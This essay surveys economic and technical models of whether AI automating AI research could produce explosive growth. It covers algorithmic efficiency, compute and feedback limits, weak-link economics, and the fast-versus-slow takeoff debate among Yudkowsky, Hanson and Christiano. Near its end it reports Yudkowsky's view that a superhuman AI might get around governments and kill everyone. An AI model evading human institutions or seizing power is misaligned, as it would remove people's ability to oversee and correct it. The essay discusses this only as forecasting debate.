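Small trials are a poor guide if the best ideas help only in large models. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible and found that the most important ones helped only in large models.

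Researchers started with a small modern language model, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The researchers then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

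A later change in how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training data also helps large training runs more than small ones. At the scale of 2023 training runs, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

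Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If the finding holds at the frontier, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms comes from a few old ones that help more as companies train larger models. With fixed chips, that benefit would stop growing. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines comes from this research and counts only progress that doesn't depend on scale, which is about 9% a year. Using that estimate alone would reduce efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.1. That is probably much too low, because the estimate comes from training and is weak evidence of how cheaply companies can run their models.

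Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual assumption, in which better algorithms multiply the value of any amount of compute, is wrong. They illustrate an extreme alternative with the equation

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms achieve nothing until the company gets more chips. An AI workforce could invent brilliant algorithms and have no machine large enough to benefit from them.

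But they also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies were paying for larger and larger runs. A company that could not get more chips would have its AI workers look for algorithms that suit the chips it had. We can't tell from past data how many such algorithms exist, since hardly anyone at the frontier has had a reason to look for them.

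The supply of chips is still growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. While that continues, algorithms that need scale will continue to bring benefits, but no faster than the chips arrive. Shortages of power or capital, or public opposition, could slow the growth. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

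### Data and feedback

Even with better algorithms and more chips, a model learns little about a task without feedback on whether it has succeeded. Much recent progress has come from letting models practise on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. On such tasks, an AI workforce can produce its own training data by making many attempts and learning from the successful ones.

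Much AI research depends on results that are slow to arrive. Agents can measure within minutes whether code runs faster on a chip. But it takes an expensive training run to learn whether a new design still works in a much larger model, and it can take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. A million AI workers could pursue many lines of research at once, but they would not get the first answer any sooner.

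Ord thinks AI performance may level off where there are no automatic checks, even for a company with unlimited computing power. AI systems could then become enormously more efficient without becoming better than people at everything.

Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress of this kind could end an acceleration. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI workers can improve only one of them. If they reduce the computing power it needs to almost nothing, the total falls by half. The other process then uses nearly all of the computing power that remains, so further improvements to the first have almost no effect. Progress can also reach a natural limit. Code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. In either case, the result is what they call a "growth spurt",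 which fades unless AI starts to help with the rest of the work.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from and more material for later training. Anson Ho and others concluded instead in a 2024 study that most new algorithms let models get more out of the data they have. Developers can remove bad text only once, but AI systems could help design new practice tasks indefinitely.

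An AI workforce confined to checkable problems could also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would make slow and scarce feedback matter less. But this would be a deep discovery of the kind that Cunningham and Shetty found agents weren't yet making. There are at least rough estimates of the limits on tasks and experiments, but hardly any of the limits on data.

### The time each loop takes

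Before a discovery can improve the AI workforce, someone has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Jones's equation leaves out this delay and models improvement as continuous, with every discovery making the whole workforce better at once. Ord calls the time needed to complete one loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a finite-time singularity.

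Suppose each loop takes three months and squares a system's score on some scale. A score of 10 would reach 10¹⁶ after one year and 10²⁵⁶ after two. This growth is far faster than exponential, and the score's doubling time shrinks towards zero. But only four loops fit into each year, so the score is finite on every date, however large a finite improvement each loop makes.

Now suppose the first loop takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 12 months, so infinitely many loops fit into a year. Even if each loop adds only one point, the score passes every finite number before the year ends.

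Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions to hold together. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to more than any finite amount. In the continuous equations, nearly all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity, but when loops take time, super-exponential growth normally occurs without one.

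No real loop can become arbitrarily short. Ord gives examples of loops that take seconds (an AI system rewriting the software around itself), months (a better training process) and decades (a new generation of chip-making machines). The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their benefits to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

He therefore thinks that an explosion could have several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI workers shortened the loop, then settle into a faster exponential when they could shorten it no further. Eventually it would level off as the systems approached some limit on capability. Progress in the middle phase could still be very fast. If each loop took a month and improved the systems by 50%, the systems would improve about 130-fold every year.

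### Retraining

The most obvious limit on the loop's speed is the time it takes to train a new model from scratch, which can be three months or more at the frontier. That is short at the present pace of software progress but would be long in an explosion. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software progress speeds up tenfold in 17 months, and by then the software's efficiency would double about every two weeks. It would double six or seven times during a three-month training run, so the new model would be badly out of date when it was finished.

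A company could avoid this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If software becomes four times as efficient, the company can train for half as long and still get twice as much out of the run. If it always divided the gains this way, a three-month run would shrink to about five days after the 8.5 doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The models would improve less with each run, so the acceleration would be slower, but it could continue. Ord discusses a similar proposal by Eth and Davidson, in which AI systems repeatedly speed up their own training. He expects training time to eventually reach a minimum, which he thinks would end any approach to a singularity.

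Davidson and three co-authors argued in 2023 that developers can improve AI capabilities significantly without expensive retraining. They can give a model better tools, adjust it with a short period of extra training, or find software that runs it with less computing power. Running models with less computing power immediately increases the number of AI workers, and this kind of efficiency matters most in Tadepalli's model. But it does not make each worker more skilled, and Cunningham and Shetty's agents need more skill to reach the higher branches.

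While a new model trains, the existing AI workers can also continue their research and collect improvements for the one after it, although they remain at the old level of skill until the new model is ready. Together, these methods make retraining a weak objection to an acceleration lasting a year or two, though it is a much better objection to predictions of an explosion within days or weeks.

### Which limits stop an acceleration?

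With a fixed stock of chips, an acceleration stops if the work left to people shrinks too slowly, if AI work per chip grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, or if extra thinking can't replace experiments. In each case the growth rate eventually falls, even though the software is still improving. The same happens if algorithms depend on scale and AI workers can't find others that work well without more chips.

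More chips would help with all of these except the tasks that only people can do. A company that can't replace experiments with thought can still progress as fast as its supply of computing power allows. Growth would then depend on building factories and data centres, which is closer to the accelerating-trend view than to a burst of progress inside a few companies.

A lack of feedback restricts the acceleration to skills that AI systems can practise and check, at least until they can learn with less feedback. If those skills are enough to keep improving AI software, the loop can continue while other abilities lag behind. A minimum generation time limits how fast progress can become, and retraining delays it, but neither makes the growth rate return to its original level.

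The objections based on efficiency and experiments are therefore the most serious, and the evidence on both is inconclusive. Tadepalli's interval for efficiency returns extends from well below 1 to well above it, and one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is below 1 while the other is above.

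## Would faster AI research make the whole economy grow faster?

With a fixed stock of chips, the loop inside an AI company can stall because extra thinking can't replace experiments. The economy as a whole can use its output to build more chips, along with the factories and power stations they need, and then use the chips to produce more. But much of the economy consists of work such as building, nursing and cooking, which better AI software may not speed up at all.

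### When machines make both goods and ideas

Many later models build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose research equation is used above. They divided all work into tasks and treated AI as the latest stage in the long shift of tasks from people to machines. As Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarise the result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in both production and research, but the tasks it can't do may hold growth back.

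Two equations are enough to show why full automation is so powerful. Let K be the stock of capital, which here means machines, buildings and computers. Let A be the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, s the share of output that people invest, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. If machines do all the work of production, output is A·K, and

growth rate of K = s·A − d

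Labour doesn't appear in the equation, so a shortage of workers can't slow growth, but growth can still be slow. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy, capital is worth about 2.5 years of output, so A is 1/2.5, or 0.4. People invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, so the growth rate is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. If human researchers raised A by 1% a year, growth would speed up every year but take about 150 years to reach 30%.

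The second equation puts machines in charge of research too. It is Jones's equation with capital in place of researchers, and c is a constant:

growth rate of A = c·K^λ / A^β

In the software loop, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. In this model, it accelerates for any constant β, as long as investment more than replaces the capital that wears out. Even if ideas quickly get much harder to find, K keeps growing exponentially, so research effort does too and A keeps rising. Every rise in A raises the growth rate of K, so a large β delays the acceleration but can't prevent it. The results differ because the number of chips is fixed in the software loop, while the economy in this model can always make more.

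### Factories that build factories

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews this literature and finds that automating production alone would have dramatic effects, because machines could then replicate themselves. The 3% above is not dramatic, but automation would probably change the numbers used to calculate it. A factory that runs eight hours a day because its workers go home could run for 24, and might produce up to three times as much. And if most income went to the owners of machines, they might invest much more of it.

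The table shows how long a fully automated economy would take to double its stock of capital if technology did not improve and 5% of capital wore out each year.

| Yearly output per unit of capital | 20% of output invested | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (today's figure) | 23 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 18 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 2 years | 9 months | 5 months |

Robots that build robots could therefore produce explosive growth without any new ideas, but only if people invested far more than they do today or capital were far more productive. For the economy to double every two weeks or so, as Hanson forecasts, capital would have to produce its own value about every three weeks, even if people reinvested everything.

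The world's stock of AI chips, one kind of capital, already doubles about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But chip makers get their buildings, chemicals, machine tools and electricity from a much larger economy that grows slowly. An industry worth a few percent of output can double every year for a while by drawing resources from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do.

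### Loops that are too weak alone

The cases so far require full automation. In a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask whether several partial loops could together accelerate growth. They model a network of research fields in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software research. An economic loop also connects all the fields, because higher output pays for more research in each.

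A made-up example shows how two feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the amount software improves each year by 0.7%. Steady percentage growth requires that amount to rise by 1%, so software's percentage growth would slow without help from hardware. Suppose the same is true of hardware, and that a 1% improvement in either one also raises the yearly improvement in the other by 0.4%. When both improve by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

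Hardware and software accelerate together only if each helps the other. If better hardware helped software but better software did nothing for hardware, hardware progress would fade as before, and so would its help to software. In general, two such loops accelerate together if the product of the two link strengths exceeds the product of the two shortfalls. Here the links multiply to 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) and the shortfalls to 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), so both accelerate. If each link were 0.2, their product would be 0.04, and both would fade.

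Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation that they describe as simple and base on recent trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, with growth becoming explosive some time before then. In a shorter account, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists say that AI spread throughout the economy could boost both goods production and non-AI technology.

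The six years start only once AI does all software research, and they assume that past trends in AI progress continue, which they may not. In the made-up example, the combined loops exceed the threshold by only 0.1, and if software and hardware both start by doubling every year, they take about 14 years to reach infinity. So the strength of the links matters as much as whether they exist, and nobody has measured that strength well.

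The economic loop could matter to one AI company long before it matters to a country. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of the research loop and the loops through money, and progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. They estimate that the research loop contributes about 0.6 (research gains of 9% per ECI point, compared with the 15% it would need alone). If computing power gets two thirds of the weight in research, their other figures imply that each ECI point would have to raise a company's revenue by about 4% to supply the remaining 0.4. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, better models alone would have had to almost double Anthropic's revenue.

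That is plausible for an AI company. Revenue at these companies has grown about threefold a year, although not all of the growth came from better models. But if the research gain was 3% per point, which may be more accurate, revenue would have had to more than triple. AI companies also get most of the money they spend from investors, so for now the loop depends more on what investors expect than on what customers pay. For the whole economy, by the same calculation, GDP would have to rise by 4% per ECI point, and it has not come close to that.

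### Weak links

The main economic argument against a fast acceleration is that output depends on many tasks, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with unlimited recipes still needs cooks. Economists call such tasks weak links. Every task is essential if σ, the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli also uses, is below 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for 10% of spending. At this value of σ, 1 divided by output is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of spending.

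1. Before the change, the terms for the two groups of tasks are 0.1 and 0.9. They add up to 1, so output is 1.
2. The tasks that AI has taken over now cost nothing, and their term falls from 0.1 to 0.
3. The sum is 0.9, so output is 1/0.9 = 1.11.

Infinite productivity in a tenth of the economy raises output by only 11%. For other values, Jones and Tonetti give the formula

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − share of spending))^(σ/(1 − σ))

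The table applies it to several shares of US GDP. Software's share is estimated at about 2%, and the share for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, is assumed to be about a third.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 times | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 10% of spending | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
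| Cognitive work, a third of spending | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of spending | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, an unlimited supply of perfect remote workers would raise output by less than a fifth. The result varies enormously across the columns, though, and at σ = 1 automating even one task would make output infinite.

The calculation also holds everything else constant, including the number of people who do the remaining tasks, so in the 10% example the workers replaced by AI would have nothing to do. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by 23% instead of 11%. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, displaced workers could double the labour available for the remaining human tasks, and the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. These gains are larger but still finite, and workers would need time to retrain, as a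 programmer would to become a good electrician.

A weak link can also disappear without AI learning to do the task. Lifts needed an operator until manufacturers put buttons inside. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks that people have always had to do, so they allow for new ways of doing a task but not for products that make it unnecessary. If AI workers are good at redesigning products around whatever is scarce, σ should be higher over decades than over a few years.

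### Why the acceleration could be slow

To see what weak links imply for growth, Jones and Tonetti first examined how automation contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each period. In private business in the United States, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. Once machines take over a task, they improve at it about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Without further automation after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

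These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' advantage could have been as small as 0.1 percentage points a year. The estimates are also still changing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Their March version is marked as preliminary.

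They then model a future in which automation and research speed each other up. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster.

| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
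| Yearly fall in tasks left to people, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income becomes infinite | not in the main case | before 2060, if machines can do every task |

Growth accelerates in both simulations, but in the first, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines will eventually be able to do every task. After that, growth explodes if they can. If a few essential tasks always require people, growth instead falls towards the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year.

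In the second simulation, weak links delay the explosion but don't stop it. A simple equation with the same strength of feedback reaches infinity after about 23 years, whereas the full model takes about 40. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws the same conclusion more generally, that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers forward, because someone who wants to do damage only has to break one link.

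Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts this timing and adds that AI could help researchers make faster progress against diseases in the meantime. Economists also disagree about how large the modest effects will be over the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 percentage points a year.

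### How fast would machines have to take over?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. But Jones and Tonetti's equations can produce explosive growth too. When the split of income between labour and capital is stable, income per person grows at roughly

0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires an x of about 21%. So people's share of tasks would have to shrink by about a fifth every year, instead of the historical 1.7%. Starting from the 19% that people did in 2023, they would be doing about 2.4% of tasks after ten years.

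The explosion view and the steady-growth view differ most clearly here. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly from expecting automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The blogger puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario at 13% in 2040. Their March version puts it at 9.6%, but both figures are far below 30%.

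We can't tell from history how large x will be, because past automation relied on machines designed for each task, and no company has had a general-purpose worker it could copy. The computer industry automated faster than almost any other, and its x was still only 4%. The remaining tasks might be the hardest, since companies usually automate the easier and more valuable ones first. But an AI system that learned new jobs the way a person does could take over many kinds of work at once. An x that stays above 20% for a decade would be unlike anything in Jones and Tonetti's data, but weak links alone don't rule it out.

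Their slow scenario is closer to an explosion than it looks. Growth becomes explosive if Φ, a measure of feedback, is above 1. For private business Φ is 0.95, which eventually leads to growth of 19% a year. By their rough formula, raising σ from 0.30 to about 0.32 would bring Φ to 1. But growth would still accelerate slowly. Even at σ = 0.5, where the formula gives a Φ of 1.3, an economy that starts at 2% growth needs more than a century to reach infinity. Whether growth eventually explodes is therefore very sensitive to σ, but the conclusion that it would take a long time is much less so, provided that automation starts at its historical pace.

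### Rules, resources, habits and tastes

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a broader case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments. Besiroglu later discussed them in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. One argument for explosive growth is that AI systems would serve as extra workers in an economy with increasing returns to scale, the idea behind Roodman's example. The obvious objections are that governments might forbid companies to replace people with AI, materials might run out, companies might be slow to change, and customers might prefer people.

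Regulation could keep growth down. Governments can require licences for AI doctors, ban robot lorries or refuse permission for power stations, and voters who fear for their jobs may want them to. Cunningham and colleagues say that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. Those who expect an explosion reply that the restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would overtake all the others combined in about 13 years. This reply is strong if the country can make everything it needs, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a handful of governments could stop it from getting them.

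Physical limits will eventually end explosive growth, but they leave room for an enormous expansion first. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 35 years. Nearer obstacles include the supply of copper and suitable land, and the years it takes to open a mine.

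The equations for full automation can include such resources. If a tenth of all income goes to resources whose supply can't grow, and other inputs can partly replace them, growth accelerates when r for technology in general is above 0.1. Jones and Tonetti use a λ of 1 and a β of 3 for research across the economy, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. That makes r about a third, so scarce resources wouldn't prevent an acceleration. They would if nothing could replace them, or if growth used them up, as in Roodman's simulation.

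Slow adoption can keep growth ordinary rather than explosive, even if the total gain is the same. If AI eventually makes output ten times as large and the gain arrives over ten years, output grows by about 26% a year. If it arrives over fifty years, output grows by less than 5% a year. Karpathy expects the gain to arrive slowly. One reply is that although existing companies would have to reorganise around AI workers, new companies staffed by them from the start would not, and could take customers from those that waited. I find this reply more convincing for software and finance than for hospitals, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and patients' trust before it can treat anyone.

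Some customers will also want people to do certain jobs even when machines could. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class, calming an elderly patient with dementia and playing professional sport. If such work made up 5% of spending and machines became infinitely good at everything else, total output under the weak-links formula could reach at most 3.6 times its original level at σ = 0.3, or 20 times at σ = 0.5. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach the first limit in about 5 years and the second in about 11. So a preference for people might limit how long explosive growth lasts without preventing it, although growth would slow well before output reached the limit.

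Explosive growth of 30% a year would require governments to permit the new work, companies to adopt it and suppliers to find the materials, all within the same few years. A long delay in any one of these would keep growth near its usual rate.

### Faster AI research without faster growth

All of this assumes that AI systems that get better at AI research also get better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help them produce economic output. Only narrow capabilities are part of the research loop, so an AI system that kept getting better at finding faster training methods could keep the loop accelerating even if it never got better at managing a building site.

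Whether the rest of the economy would benefit depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to broad capabilities, and on whether later gains add less. Suppose the first tenfold gain in efficiency makes AI 10% more useful in the economy, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Even if efficiency rose tenfold every year, then every month, then every week, the total gain in usefulness would never exceed about 21%.

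Such a split could arise because AI systems get feedback much faster on code than on a negotiation or a patient's treatment. Cunningham and colleagues note that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Scaling up existing methods might therefore be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but not at much other work, where there is too little data.

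They admit that a clean division between the two kinds of capability is a strong simplification. Faster progress on tasks with clear answers would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which have economic value of their own, and some of that progress could eventually spread to work that is harder to check. AI research may also be less narrow than this account requires, because researchers have to choose problems, interpret confusing results and guess which ideas will still work in a much larger model. An AI system that could do all of this without help would probably be useful in many other occupations, although it would still need robots for physical work.

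The evidence about agents so far fits the narrow account better. In Cunningham and Shetty's comparison, agents have been good at making code faster but weak at the deep discoveries that people make. If that continued, a company's algorithms could improve quickly while its customers noticed little difference.

A purely narrow acceleration would also have trouble paying for itself. In Davidson and colleagues' economic loop, AI raises output and part of the output buys more chips. Better algorithms that don't make AI more useful to customers bring in no extra revenue, so the company developing them has to rely on investors or continue with the chips it already has. Without more chips, it would face all the limits on experiments and training that come with a fixed stock. It would therefore have a strong reason to put its AI researchers to work on broader skills, by collecting data from real workplaces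 or finding ways to learn from fewer examples.

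## Would the change come as a jump or as a curve?

Growth can become very fast without changing suddenly. Suppose world output doubles in 20 years, then in 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. This is a hyperbolic path, on which yearly growth averages 3.5% during the first doubling and 74% during the fifth. Output grows to 32 times its starting level in less than 39 years, but the trend never breaks. Someone who fitted the right curve to the first two doublings could have predicted the rest.

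A change of growth mode, like those Hanson finds in the historical record, could instead take output from doubling every 20 years to doubling every month or so, with little in between. Suppose a new industry makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every month, while everything else keeps doubling every 20 years. After five months the industry has added about 3% to output, which could look like a normal year's growth. After ten months it has doubled output. Both parts of the economy grow at constant rates, so the jump appears only in the total, and anyone who measured the new industry separately would have seen it coming.

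Writers on AI call the transition to superhuman systems the "takeoff", and have long argued about whether it will be fast or slow. These terms conflate speed with suddenness. A textbook from the French organisation CeSIA separates the two, noting that even a fast takeoff could be continuous if it followed a predictable pattern. The blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast".

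### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument on this subject, in a series of blog posts in 2008 and again in person in 2011. They disagreed mainly about whether one AI project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world or the gains would spread.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) revisited the dispute and asked why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already discovered. Our ancestors did leave the chimpanzees behind, because chimpanzees could not copy the genes for a better brain.

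Yudkowsky expected improvements in AI to spread as poorly as genes do. AI projects might differ so much that none could use another's code, and the leaders would keep their best ideas secret. An AI system could also use each improvement immediately to look for the next one, so a seven-day lead over the nearest competitor could grow into a large technological gap. He thought so mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh most other considerations.

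Hanson expected a world economy of AI systems in which no single system could get far ahead of the rest. In Yudkowsky's account of this position, successful methods replace the others until AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements, so most of each system's progress comes from outside it. A firm earns more by selling an innovation to thousands of customers than by keeping it to itself. Firms that fall behind can catch up cheaply. Growth could still be extremely fast, but many firms would share it.

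Events since then have partly supported both views. Nearly all the leading companies build on the transformer, so a technique that works at one often works at another, as Hanson expected. But there are only a few such companies, and they keep many of their methods secret, two of the conditions Yudkowsky listed for a local takeoff. Yudkowsky had already moved some way towards Hanson's view because of chess programs, which improved faster once their developers shared code.

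If gains spread, each advance is small compared with the whole economy, so total output should follow a curve. If one project gets ahead privately, its gains might not appear in total output until very late.

### A nuclear pile

Yudkowsky introduced his 2013 paper with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

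The pile was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were emitted late. Without those delayed neutrons, k was below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt (immediate) neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An increase of less than 1% in k would have made the reaction about 1,200 times as fast.

In the paper, k stands for the return on reinvested intelligence:

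- If k is below 1, AI systems improve themselves a little and then stall.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but says that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- If k is well above 1 for prompt improvements, such as rewriting software or renting more computers, AI races ahead without waiting for new chip factories.

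Yudkowsky argues for the last case by pointing out that people invented farming, science and computers but could not use any of them to build themselves better brains. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own speed, size and algorithms, so its growth curve should be much steeper.

Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy with uranium, but he returned to the nuclear pile in his online discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had written that before any AI is great at self-improvement, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that a pile behaves completely differently at a k of 0.999 than at a k of 1.001.

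A k just above 1 gives a very different result from a k just below 1 in a nuclear pile because neutron generations are so short. Suppose two piles start with the same number of neutrons, but one has a k of 0.999 and the other 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first has less than 0.01% of its original neutrons, while the second has about 22,000 times its original number. That takes about a second by Yudkowsky's figures for prompt neutrons. An AI loop that takes three months completes only 40 generations in ten years, and by then the same two values of k produce a difference of only 8%.

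Crossing the threshold causes a jump only if the loop is also very short or k suddenly rises well past 1.

### Christiano's test

According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano has taken over from Hanson as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. Christiano also wrote *Hyperbolic growth*, which lists the doubling times of world output, and he says this history strongly influences his view of the future.

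Christiano argues in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that weaker AI will already have transformed the world before much stronger AI arrives. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is worth almost as much. If it makes sense to spend some amount on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it almost certainly made sense to spend half as much on one that could merely transform it, and collect six months of enormous profits. Because many investors are looking for such opportunities, someone should already have taken any huge one.

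A "slow" takeoff would be quite dramatic. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that if you draw the slow and fast curves so that they reach superhuman AI on the same date, the slow one is higher at every earlier moment. Yudkowsky thinks this comparison is rigged, because people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect superhuman AI to arrive later.

Christiano proposed that takeoff counts as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. The hyperbolic path at the start of this section counts as slow, because its first four-year doubling runs from year 32 to year 36 and its first one-year doubling begins in year 38. The economy with the new industry does not, because its output doubles in ten months after decades of slow growth.

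But the test measures how much warning the output figures would give, not whether growth breaks from its earlier path. Growth along a smooth hyperbola fails the test if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. An economy could also pass after an overnight jump, if its doubling time fell to four years and stayed there for four years.

A comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, shows where the boundary between a jump and a curve lies if AI can fully replace human work. Total output is then human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year.

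1. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from 2 to 4.
2. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output. Over those four years the total roughly doubled, from 1.01 to 2.
3. Human output was growing too, so the economy completed its four-year doubling just in time.

If AI output instead rose tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. In the four years before, AI would have added 12% to the economy. AI output would grow smoothly in both cases, but only the slower case would count as a slow takeoff. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, which is close to the boundary, although it would have to keep growing at that rate until AI produced as much as everyone now alive.

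In the same comment, the leading gradualist put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at between 40% and 50%, up from 30% at the time of the original essay.

### Would output register the change in time?

Much of the 2021 discussion was about whether GDP was the right thing to measure. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until a superhuman AI killed everyone, with no period of explosive growth beforehand. He and Christiano disagreed about whether an AI system could become that capable before AI had much economic effect. Yudkowsky would not be surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had never been widely used. Christiano doubted that such prototypes would appear, and said that if one could suddenly end the world, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly.

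Yudkowsky thought that rules and institutions would keep GDP on its trend. He said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining time goes to getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He made similar claims about houses, aircraft and medical equipment. He thought an AI would have to be able to get around governments before it could double the economy, and that by then it would also be able to end the world.

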